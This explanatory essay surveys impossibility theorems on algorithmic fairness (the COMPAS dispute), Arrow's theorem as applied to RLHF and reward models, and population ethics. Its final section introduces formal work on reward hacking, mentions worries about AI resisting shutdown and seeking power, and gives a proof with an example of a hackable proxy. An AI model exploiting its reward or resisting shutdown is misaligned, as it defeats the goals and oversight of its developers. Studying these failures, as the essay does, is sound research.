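- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of those who do not reoffend whom the tool flags anyway. It was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of those who do reoffend whom the tool fails to flag. It was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants.
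- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who do reoffend. It was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high score. The developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), objected in its *Response to ProPublica* that the reporters' statistics did not account for the groups' different base rates. Northpointe preferred to compare predictive values, and on that measure a high score meant about the same for both groups.

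Each side had calculated its own measure correctly. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) later reported an error in how ProPublica had assembled its two-year data, so the exact percentages need some caution, but the conflict between the measures doesn't depend on them.

### One equation for four measures

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a single equation connects the four measures. It comes from counting the people in a group of N with base rate p:

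1. In this group, pN people reoffend. The tool flags all of them except the share given by the false negative rate, so it makes pN × (1 − FNR) correct flags.
2. Of all its flags, a share PPV are correct and a share 1 − PPV are wrong. So there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one.
3. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out:

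FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. The only exception is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly, because its false positive rate is zero in every group.

For example, a tool could have a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3.

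| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 0.40 | about 0.17 |

A designer can equalise the false positive rates, but only by making something else unequal. Raising the second group's rate to 0.40 would increase its wrong flags from 120 to 280, and only 39% of its flags would then be correct. Lowering the first group's rate to 0.17 while keeping 60% of its flags correct would mean missing 74% of its reoffenders instead of 40%.

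The equation can also show how much of the disparity in COMPAS was unavoidable. For all defendants together, 61% of the flags were correct and COMPAS missed 37% of reoffenders. If both figures had been the same for Black and white defendants, the false positive rates would have been 42% and 26%, a gap of 16 percentage points. The actual gap was 21 points, because COMPAS missed a much smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. If the false positive rate and the share of reoffenders missed had instead been equal for both groups, at their overall levels, 67% of the flags would have been correct for Black defendants and 56% for white defendants.

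### The theorem about risk scores

Many tools give a probability instead of a yes or no. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for these tools. It concerns three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, the share of people with a given score who reoffend equals that score.
- Balance for the negative class: the people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
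- Balance for the positive class: the people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that a tool can meet all three conditions only if the two groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. To prove this, let x be the average score of those who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do.

1. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, p.
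2. The average score is also (1 − p)x + py, because a share 1 − p of the group average x and a share p average y. Setting this equal to p and rearranging gives (1 − p)x = p(1 − y).
3. Suppose that x and y are the same in both groups. If y is 1, then x is 0, and the tool predicts perfectly. If y is less than 1, then p/(1 − p) equals x/(1 − y), which is the same in both groups, so the base rates are equal.

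When the base rates are equal, a tool can always meet the conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score. This score would not distinguish between people, but more informative scores may also meet the conditions.

### Why the theorem applies to neural networks

Unlike many impossibility theorems, this one requires only a table of predictions and outcomes, and it holds for every such table, not just in a rare worst case. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that it does not matter whether a neural network, a questionnaire or a judge made the predictions. Their example is a medical test for a disease that more women than men carry.

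Anyone with the data can also check the hypotheses. If the base rates are 51% and 39% and some predictions are wrong, neither exception applies. A larger network or more training data can help only by bringing the predictions closer to perfection. Replacing the software with a human judge doesn't avoid the problem, because the same arithmetic applies to the judge's predictions.

The same check shows where the theorem doesn't apply. A chatbot that drafts letters isn't predicting a yes-or-no outcome for members of two groups, so the theorem has no bearing on whether it is fair. A phone that recognises its owner's face does make yes-or-no judgements, but near-perfect accuracy is a realistic aim there. If the phone fails more often for people with dark skin, the theorem doesn't show that the disparity is unavoidable.

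The theorems are usually summarized as showing that no algorithm can be fair, which goes well beyond what they prove. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, quotes one scholar's conclusion that "There is no such thing as an unbiased program". Kleinberg and colleagues conclude only that, outside the two exceptions, any set of risk scores will be open to natural criticisms on grounds of bias. The broader claim follows only if one assumes that fairness requires exact equality on all these measures at once.

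### How close to equality a tool can get

The requirement of exact equality is the easiest part of that assumption to give up. A court that objects to false positive rates of 45% and 23% might accept 27% and 23%, so the claim that no algorithm can be fair should also be tested with small differences allowed. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum et al., 2023) lets the false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value each differ slightly between groups. It concludes that a margin of five percentage points is usually enough to meet all three criteria when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes when they differ by 20.

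They tested this on five real datasets, covering exams in Ukraine and Portugal, loans in Taiwan, diabetes in Bangladesh, and an American survey on topics such as employment and commuting. For each prediction task, a program searched for a selection of people that kept all three measures within the margin, even though 30% of the selections had to be wrong. It found a solution for at least one selection size in 29 of the 32 combinations of a task and a characteristic such as sex or race.

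Whether a solution existed depended on more than the gap in base rates. For the Ukrainian German exam, the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones, and there was no solution. For commuting times in the American survey, the base rates of the racial groups ranged from 49% to 69%, a slightly wider gap, but there were solutions when up to 55% of people were selected. Base rates near 50% leave more room for a solution. Selecting fewer people also helps if the tool is well calibrated, because its most confident predictions are more often right.

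Chouldechova's equation suggests the same for the COMPAS data. With base rates of 51% and 39%, it permits predictive values of 64% and 59%, false negative rates of 55% and 50%, and false positive rates of about 27% and 23%, so the two groups differ by no more than five points on each measure. However, a tool with these rates would miss more than half of all reoffenders, whereas COMPAS missed 37%.

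This is compatible with a theorem about approximate fairness that Kleinberg and colleagues also proved, though the two results may seem to conflict. The theorem states that if a tool nearly meets their three conditions, the groups must have nearly equal base rates or the predictions must be nearly perfect. But "nearly" can allow large differences. For a tolerance of 5%, their formula requires only that the base rates be within about 32 percentage points of each other, or that reoffenders in both groups have an average score of at least 68%. For a tolerance of 0.1%, the base rates have to be within about three points unless prediction is almost perfect. The theorem's tolerances are proportional, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with those of Bell and colleagues.

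In the experiments, the program that searched for acceptable selections already knew each person's outcome, which a real tool has to predict. The results therefore show that approximate fairness is mathematically possible, but not that a developer could train a model to achieve it, and Bell and colleagues leave open how to find such a model. Somebody also has to decide whether a given margin is small. A gap of five percentage points in false positive rates means 5,000 more wrong flags for every 100,000 people who would not have reoffended. Bell and colleagues advise consulting the people concerned and settling the margin in advance.

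### Whether fairness requires these measures

Hedden questions whether fairness requires even approximate equality on most of these measures. He imagines giving each person a coin marked with its chance of landing heads, then assigning the people at random to two rooms. An algorithm uses the marked chance as each person's score and predicts heads for everyone who scores above 50%.

Suppose that room A has twelve coins marked 75% and eight marked 12.5%, and room B has ten marked 60% and ten marked 40%. If the coins land heads exactly as often as marked, ten of the twenty people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the false negative rate is 10% in A and 40% in B, and the positive predictive value is 75% in A and 60% in B. The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B only because the coins there are harder to predict.

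Hedden argues that nobody in room B has been wronged, because the algorithm ignores the rooms and no other method would predict better. If the algorithm is fair, then equality on these measures can't be a requirement of fairness. He rules out all eleven measures he considers except calibration within groups, including predictive parity, which Northpointe relied on, and ProPublica's error rates. If calibration is the only statistical requirement, the theorem no longer shows that fairness is impossible, because a tool can be calibrated whatever the base rates are.

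Hedden doesn't claim that courts are like rooms full of coins. Race, unlike a room number, influences people's lives and therefore the facts a tool uses to make its predictions. He allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness, and that a calibrated algorithm may be unfair for other reasons. But one fair algorithm that violates a supposed requirement of fairness is enough to show that fairness doesn't require it.

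#### Replies to Hedden

In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply she wrote with three colleagues. They argue that morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints. If they are right, conclusions about what is fair for coins may not apply to defendants.

Lily Hu objected in 2025 to calibration, the one measure that Hedden keeps. The case for calibration is that a score should mean the same thing whichever group a person belongs to. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Hu points out that everyone belongs to many groups, and that only a perfectly accurate tool is calibrated for all of them. COMPAS scores, for example, were roughly calibrated by race, but ProPublica found that about 61% of the men rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with about 48% of the women. A high score therefore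 overstated women's risk relative to men's. Hedden could reply that calibration is necessary only for certain groups, but he would then need a reason for choosing them.

The philosophers Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King argued in 2025 that fairness means caring equally about each group. They treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unfairness. In the COMPAS data, Black defendants had about three false positives for every two false negatives, while white defendants had about three for every four.

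The theorems don't make that difference unavoidable. In the example with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the first group has 200 wrong flags and 200 missed reoffenders, and the second has 120 of each. In general, two groups with the same PPV and the same FNR have the same ratio of wrong flags to missed reoffenders, whatever their base rates. So a tool can satisfy both Babic and Johnson King's measure and Northpointe's, though it may need different cutoffs for the two groups.

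Seth Lazar and Jake Stone proposed in 2023 that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the developers could improve its accuracy for that group without an unreasonable loss of accuracy for others. Hedden's algorithm passes this test because nobody could improve its predictions for room B. Many real tools may fail it, since developers can often collect better data about the group for which a tool works badly. *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (Beigang 2023) keeps both sides' requirements from the COMPAS dispute but modifies them so they no longer conflict.

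Hedden's example refutes the assumption that a fair algorithm must satisfy every measure, but it doesn't show that unequal error rates are harmless when a tool helps decide who goes to jail. The replies are most convincing about decisions of that kind. The theorems can't settle this disagreement because it is about what fairness means.

### Looking beyond the prediction

A perfect predictor is one of the theorem's two exceptions, so it would meet both sides' definitions of fairness in the COMPAS dispute. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that it could still be unjust. If it identified every defendant who would reoffend, judges who followed it would jail a larger share of Black defendants than of white ones. Green attributes the difference in reoffending largely to past and present discrimination, so these judges would be punishing people for conditions that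 others imposed on them.

Green thinks that the theorem seems so troubling because researchers study one decision in isolation and take everything else for granted. He recommends changes on either side of the decision:

- Before it, governments can reduce the difference in base rates. Better access to education, welfare and affordable housing reduces crime, and legislators can repeal laws that made certain behaviour a crime in order to control minorities.
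- After it, courts can make a high score less harmful. Several places have stopped seeking detention before trial for minor and non-violent offences and have seen no increase in reoffending. Others offer high-risk defendants support instead of jail.

These proposals do not refute the theorem, and Green accepts that satisfying all the measures at once remains impossible for decisions about people in an unequal society. The first kind of reform aims to equalize base rates, the theorem's other exception, so that its hypotheses no longer hold. The second kind reduces the harm that a wrong flag does without changing the arithmetic. Neither helps a court that has to choose a cutoff this year, but both show that choosing between measures isn't the only option. Hedden argues differently but reaches a similar practical conclusion. If an algorithm is fair but its use has unjust results, the best remedy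 may be to change the decision or the society around it.

ProPublica's base rates are rates of arrest, not of crime. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, a tool can be calibrated to the records and still overstate how often Black defendants commit crimes. Green believes a real difference remains after allowing for this.

Kasy (2024) argues in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* that most fairness measures count a decision as biased if it departs from what would maximise profit, so they reflect the interests of the lender or employer more than those of disadvantaged groups. He would prefer researchers to study how automated decisions change people's welfare. These effects are harder to measure than error rates, but they are closer to what worries people about unfair algorithms.

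### What courts and legislators have chosen

Courts and legislators have to make decisions before philosophers agree on a measure of fairness, and they have not all favoured the same one. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when sentencing, but not to let the scores decide the sentence. It also required a warning that studies had raised questions about whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high-risk. The court did not choose between ProPublica's measure and Northpointe's, but it accepted that a tool may take a defendant's sex into account if this makes the tool more accurate. This in effect puts calibration ahead of treating men and women identically.

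One way to equalise false positive rates would be to set a higher cutoff for Black defendants, but Green notes that this would often break American law against treating people differently because of race. If scores are calibrated and everybody has the same cutoff, error rates will usually differ when base rates do. The law therefore tends to favour Northpointe's side of the trade-off, even though no legislature voted on the two measures.

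New York City chose a different measure for hiring. Since 2023 it has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish audits comparing how often the tools select people of each sex and race, though the law sets no pass mark. Equal selection rates, known as statistical parity, can be checked without knowing how well rejected applicants would have done the job, which employers never find out. But when base rates differ between groups, even a perfect predictor fails this measure, and Kleinberg and colleagues show that it conflicts with calibration and also with the two balance conditions taken together. Statistical parity suits hiring better than bail, where Chouldechova finds it hard to justify.

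These choices depend on which errors people consider worse and who they think should bear them. Defendants, victims, employers and applicants are likely to rank the measures differently, and Arrow's theorem is about combining such rankings into one.

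## Arrow's theorem and the claim that AI cannot follow everyone's values

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options meets five reasonable conditions. The theorem bears on AI because companies train each chatbot on the judgements of many people, who often disagree about what it should say. Some writers conclude that aligning an AI with everyone's values is impossible. This is obviously true in one sense, since a chatbot can't please both people who want it to give political opinions and people who don't. Arrow's theorem is about whether there is a good way to settle such disagreements.

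### Arrow's five conditions

A ranking rule takes each person's ranking of the options and returns one ranking for the group. Arrow wanted a rule with these properties:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings people submit.
- Coherence: the group ranking covers every pair of options, and if it puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C. Ties are allowed.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
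- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B, and not on what anyone thinks of C.
- No dictator: there is no single person whose preferences the group ranking always follows.

Majority voting on each pair of options fails the second condition. Suppose that three people submit these rankings:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
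| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cara | C | A | B |

Ana and Cara prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cara prefer C to A. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle after the French mathematician who described it in 1785.

A proof of Arrow's theorem uses the same three rankings. A group of people is decisive if the rule ranks one option above another whenever everyone in the group does, however other people rank them.

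1. By unanimity, all the people together are decisive.
2. Divide a decisive group into two parts. Let the first part rank the options like Ana, the second like Ben, and everyone outside the group like Cara. Both parts prefer B to C, so the rule puts B above C.
3. If the rule also puts A above C, it has sided with the first part against everyone else. If it doesn't, then B is above A, and it has sided with the second part against everyone else.
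4. This victory extends to other pairs. Suppose that the first part won on A against C. Let its members rank A, then C, then some option D, while everyone else puts C above both A and D. The rule puts A above C, and by unanimity it puts C above D, so it puts A above D however the others order those two. By independence, it always does so when the first part prefers A to D. Repeating this for other pairs shows that the first part is decisive. The same reasoning works for the second part if that part won.
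5. Every decisive group therefore contains a smaller one, until only one person is left. That person is a dictator.

### The argument for narrow alignment

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies this theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on people's choices between answers. Mishra infers that no single voting rule is the democratic one, so companies with similar raters could end up with different models. Mishra also concludes, from a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen, that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". The paper recommends that companies build models for particular groups of users and publish their voting rules. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) also relies on Arrow's theorem, though it accepts that the theorem doesn't stop human welfare from rising.

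The argument that Arrow's theorem makes alignment impossible fails the overreach test. The theorem applies equally to parliaments, juries and committees that rank job applicants. None of them meets all five conditions, yet some committees make decisions that their members accept, and some elections are much fairer than others. Anyone who concludes that no acceptable method exists for AI would have to show that an acceptable method must meet all five conditions.

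Sen's theorem shows that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also let at least two people each decide a private matter, such as the colour of their own walls. Mishra illustrates this with two raters and three answers about a political party: (1) it is fascist, (2) it isn't, and (3) its agenda is complicated. The first rater ranks them 3, 1, 2 and has the right to choose between 1 and 3. The second ranks them 2, 3, 1 and has the right to choose between 2 and 3.

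This example doesn't produce the conflict that Mishra describes, because the raters' rights exclude answers 1 and 3 but nothing excludes answer 2. There would be a conflict if the second rater ranked the answers 1, 2, 3. Both raters would then prefer answer 1 to answer 2, which would exclude answer 2 and leave no answer.

Even with a working example, Sen's theorem doesn't show that a chatbot can respect only one user's private preferences. The chatbot can avoid a certain stereotype in one person's conversations and discuss it in another's. It may have to give up unanimity when users have strong wishes about one another's conversations, but that seems a fairly small loss.

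### How a reward model combines judgements

In RLHF, raters choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, usually a neural network that gives each answer a numerical reward. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high rewards without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this method treats disagreement between raters as noise around a shared opinion. When raters really disagree, fitting the reward model amounts to holding a vote.

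The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which treats raters as noisily rational, as inverse reinforcement learning usually does. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is e^(r_A)/(e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the answers' rewards, so equal rewards give a probability of 50%. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the raters' choices most probable. At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

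Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cara each compare all three pairs. Every option takes part in six comparisons and wins three. Equal rewards fit these results best because they predict exactly three wins out of six for each option, so A, B and C tie. In the standard formula for the trained chatbot, equal rewards leave the relative frequencies of the three answers unchanged, so the tie preserves any existing preference among them. If the chatbot used to give answer A nine times as often as B, it still will.

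This method violates the independence condition. Suppose Cara moves A above C, so her ranking becomes A, C, B. Nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B, but A now wins four of its six comparisons and B still wins three, so A gets a higher reward than B.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that whenever the model is free to give any answer any reward, and the data cover every pair, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda score. An answer's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against randomly chosen alternatives. Borda's method meets Arrow's other four conditions. It tends to favour answers that most people find tolerable over those that some love and others hate.

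Adding a near-copy of one answer can change which answer gets the highest reward. Suppose three of five raters prefer answer A to answer B, so A has the higher reward. Somebody then adds C, a slightly clumsier rewording of B. The three raters now rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. Each answer is in ten comparisons, and A wins six of its ten, B wins seven and C wins two. B now gets the highest reward, although a majority still prefers A to both B and C.

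This problem is more serious for chatbots than for elections, because language models produce many rewordings of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, so that copies together count as one answer. To use it, developers must choose how to measure the similarity of two answers.

### Minorities with strong preferences

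Comparisons record which answer a person prefers but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from poor families. If 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 units, mentioning it benefits users by 3.2 units on average. But the answer that mentions it loses four comparisons out of five, so the reward model learns to score that answer lower.

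The paper proves that preference training follows the Borda count whenever something that affects raters' choices, such as their income, is missing from the reward model's input. The resulting ranking matches a ranking by average benefit if people's departures from the average have the same distribution for every answer and are independent between answers. In general, no method can recover the average from comparisons alone. But giving less weight to extreme preferences is sometimes an advantage, because the people who hold them may want something dangerous.

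Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models on a dataset in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. They tested the models on prompts that people had written to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. A model trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of these prompts. One trained only on the harmlessness data did so for 4%, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The researchers then trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each answer and judged answers by the bottom of the range. This reduced the share of prompts where the harmful answer was preferred from 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. These results are for reward models, not for chatbots trained with them.

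### Raters who misreport their preferences

In the example with five raters, the three who prefer A can make A win by lying. If they claim to prefer C to B, A still wins six comparisons, but C wins five and B only four. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that any rule that uses rankings to pick one winner, where at least three options can win, either has a dictator or sometimes lets somebody do better by misreporting their preferences. One proof shows that a rule nobody could manipulate in this way would yield a group ranking that meets Arrow's conditions.

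Raters can also gain by exaggerating. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one rater thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. If the first rater reports 3, the average is 5. Reporting 0 lowers the average to 4, which is closer to the score that rater wants. Using the median instead of the average prevents this, because the median is 6 either way.

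The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that raters can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying about their preferences, but not that they will often know when lying would help. Paid raters who follow a company's guidelines may have little reason to lie. Members of the public have more reason if they know that their votes will shape a chatbot's political answers, but one person voting from a thousand accounts could probably do more damage than a thousand people misreporting their rankings.

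### When everyone prefers the same answer

The link to Borda assumes that each answer can have any reward. A real reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen, so it calculates rewards from features of the text. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study models whose reward is a weighted sum of such features. They prove that Bradley-Terry and a wide family of similar methods can then violate even unanimity. These methods can also fail to return the majority's ranking when the majority's preferences contain no cycle and the model could represent that ranking.

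Their proof uses three very different answers and a near-copy of each. Fitting the model produces weights that suit the many comparisons between different answers, but those weights rank one answer above its near-copy, although every rater prefers the copy. The mistake hardly matters in this construction because the two answers are almost identical. Experiments are needed to find out whether real reward models make the same mistake with answers that differ in important ways, and Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical.

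Arrow's theorem doesn't make these failures unavoidable. Ge and colleagues design a method that scores each answer by how many others it beats by majority vote. It puts the highest-scoring answers first, as far as the features permit, without contradicting any unanimous preference, and it satisfies both unanimity and the condition about majority rankings. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents another algorithm, which violated the two conditions less often than Bradley-Terry on artificial and real data, including data with cycles.

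### Relaxing Arrow's conditions

Arrow's theorem covers rules that take only rankings as input. If people also report how strongly they feel, a developer can average their ratings, and the order of two answers then depends only on the ratings of those two. But this works only if an 8 from one person means roughly the same as an 8 from another. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that, in the setting that Ge and colleagues study, maximising social welfare is a linear optimisation problem, which the simplex method can solve. Halpern and colleagues note that, with only one comparison per person, a developer can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. In some models, two comparisons per person are enough.

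Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to drop the assumption of an unrestricted domain, because people's disagreements often have a pattern. Suppose three answers differ only in how blunt they are, and each rater prefers answers closer to their own ideal. The middle answer is then nobody's last choice. In a Condorcet cycle every option is somebody's last choice, so these preferences can't form one. With an odd number of raters, the favourite of the rater in the middle beats every other answer.

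*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) gives a reason to expect cycles anyway. Under its assumptions, any three answers have a fixed minimum chance of forming a cycle, so at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. For example, if three people rank answers at random, any three answers have a one in 18 chance of forming a cycle, and a set of 300 answers has a more than 99% chance of containing one. But people don't rank answers at random, and a cycle among poor answers does no harm if a better answer beats them all.

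When majority preferences form a cycle among the top answers, a chatbot can vary its answers. Nash learning from human feedback treats answering as a game in which two players each try to give the answer that more people prefer. Its solution for Ana, Ben and Cara is to give each answer a third of the time. If one answer beats all the others, the solution is to give it every time. In practice, developers also keep the model close to its earlier behaviour, which changes these proportions.

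Halpern and colleagues compare how much average satisfaction Bradley-Terry and Nash learning can lose because they lack information about how strongly people feel. They measure the loss as the ratio of the average satisfaction possible with that information to the average satisfaction each method achieves. When raters' choices closely follow their preferences, the worst-case ratio for Bradley-Terry is at least about twice the ratio for Nash learning. No method that uses one comparison from each person can guarantee a much lower ratio than Nash learning.

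*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) studies decisions based on a random sample of people and issues, which is roughly how companies collect feedback. If every issue is a yes-or-no question and the sample is large enough, majority voting picks a policy that agrees with the population nearly as often as the best available policy. The sample has to be larger if the range of available policies is more complicated.

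Qiu proves an impossibility theorem like Arrow's for issues with three or more outcomes each, but also shows that the impossibility depends on which group rankings are allowed. For example, a jury that wants to be consistent can't recommend a harsher sentence for a small burglary than for a large one. The allowed rankings can be represented by a diagram with an arrow from X to Y if, whenever an allowed ranking puts Y above X, swapping the two gives another allowed ranking. If the arrows form a loop through at least three outcomes, no rule meets Qiu's conditions. For any pattern of arrows without such a loop, Qiu constructs at least one set of allowed rankings for which some rule does meet them. Such a rule can exist partly because Qiu's version of independence covers only pairs that can be swapped in both directions, so it is a weaker condition when fewer rankings are allowed. Qiu doesn't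 determine which case a real chatbot falls into.

### Choices about who will exist

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, a paper from November 2026, cites Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, for the claim that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable requirement. Eckersley doesn't base this on Arrow's theorem, whose constraints he thinks "may not apply to AI systems". He relies on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The simplest theorem he describes, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, can be illustrated with invented numbers:

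1. Start with a million very happy people, each with a wellbeing of 100. Raise them all to 101 and add a huge number of people whose wellbeing is 1, so that their lives are barely worth living. This doesn't make things worse.
2. Now give everyone a wellbeing of 2. If the added group was large enough, this is at least as good, because it removes the inequality and most people gain.
3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. This is better.
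4. The huge population at 3 is therefore better than the original million at 100. But it also seems that some very happy population is at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living. If the original million is such a population, this is a contradiction.

Most of what a chatbot does has no effect on how many people exist. Eckersley is concerned with systems that allocate medical care or select military targets, and he argues that the same tensions appear in small decisions. He recommends objectives that leave some comparisons undecided, and he proves that at least two comparisons in such a cycle must then be undecided. If the system uses probabilities instead, at least one of the n requirements in the cycle must have at least a 1/n chance of being violated, which is 25% here. The cycle of Ana, Ben and Cara reaches the same limit for n = 3, because a rule that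 picks one of their rankings at random goes against each majority preference one time in three.

The theorem doesn't force a system to be uncertain, because a definite objective can violate one of the four requirements. Some philosophers, including Michael Huemer, accept that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a small, very happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such an answer into an AI while people disagree about it. That is a good reason for caution, but it rests on the disagreement, not the proof. An uncertain system still has to act. Eckersley's suggestions include asking a human and choosing at random, and he admits that none is ideal.

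### Choosing a rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues conclude from decades of work on Arrow's theorem that the condition to weaken is usually independence. Many rules do this, and they can disagree. The paper gives an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Borda's method gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. B wins under a third method, ranked pairs, because the majorities form a cycle and the method ignores the narrowest one, A's win over B.

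Mishra is right that the choice of rule matters and that companies should disclose it. A developer who fits a Bradley-Terry model to these voters' comparisons has in effect chosen Borda's method and answer C, perhaps without knowing it. That doesn't make all the rules equally bad. Borda's method works poorly when the data contain many near-identical answers, and averaging ratings works poorly when raters are likely to exaggerate.

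Developers can also avoid some disagreements by training several models, as Mishra recommends, or by adapting one model to each user. Halpern and colleagues warn that personal models may reinforce what people already believe. Conitzer and colleagues add that separate systems may conflict with one another and aren't always possible. A government that wants a single system for decisions affecting all its citizens still has to choose a rule.

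## Theorems about ideal agents and claims about reward hacking and shutdown

When developers combine people's judgements, the result is usually a reward, a number that training is designed to increase. AI safety researchers have proved several theorems about what can go wrong after that, and people cite them as reasons to expect AI systems to exploit flaws in their rewards, resist shutdown and seek power. Unlike Gödel and Arrow, these researchers had AI in mind, but most of their theorems are about ideal agents that always choose the best action for a fixed goal. Applying the theorems to a trained system requires a further premise about how close training comes to producing such an agent.

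### When a proxy is hackable

A reward is almost always a proxy for what the developer wants. In 2016, for example, a boat in a racing game learned to circle and collect bonus items instead of finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

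Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are allowed, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant across all policies. The abstract mentions only the constant case.

Even a proxy that ranks every action correctly can be hackable:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
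| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Proxy | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

Always choosing action 2 earns a proxy reward of 0.40 and a true reward of 0.50. Choosing action 1 45% of the time and action 3 the other 55% earns 0.45 on both. Switching from action 2 to this mixture therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

The general proof uses the same kind of mixture:

1. Suppose that neither reward is constant. If no policy is best under both, then switching from the best policy for the true reward to the best one for the proxy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. So an unhackable proxy shares a best policy with the true reward and, by the same reasoning, a worst policy.
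2. Rescale both rewards so that this best policy scores 1 and this worst policy scores 0.
3. Suppose that some other policy scores 0.5 on one reward and 0.4 on the other. A system that follows the best policy with a probability of 45%, and otherwise the worst, scores 0.45 on both. It beats the other policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, so the proxy is hackable.
4. In an unhackable pair, every policy must therefore have the same score on both rewards, which means that the rewards rank all policies identically.

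This version assumes the system can pick a policy at the start and remember its choice. Skalse and colleagues give a longer argument for systems without that memory.

### What "hackable" implies

A system that maximises the proxy in the table always chooses action 1, which is also the best action under the true reward. Switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward lowers the true reward by less than 0.1, if at all, because a policy's true reward is never below its proxy reward and never more than 0.1 above it. But if the proxy gave action 3 a reward of 1.1 instead of 0, a system that maximised it would choose action 3, the worst action. Both proxies are hackable, so the term "hackable" covers harmless flaws as well as disastrous ones.

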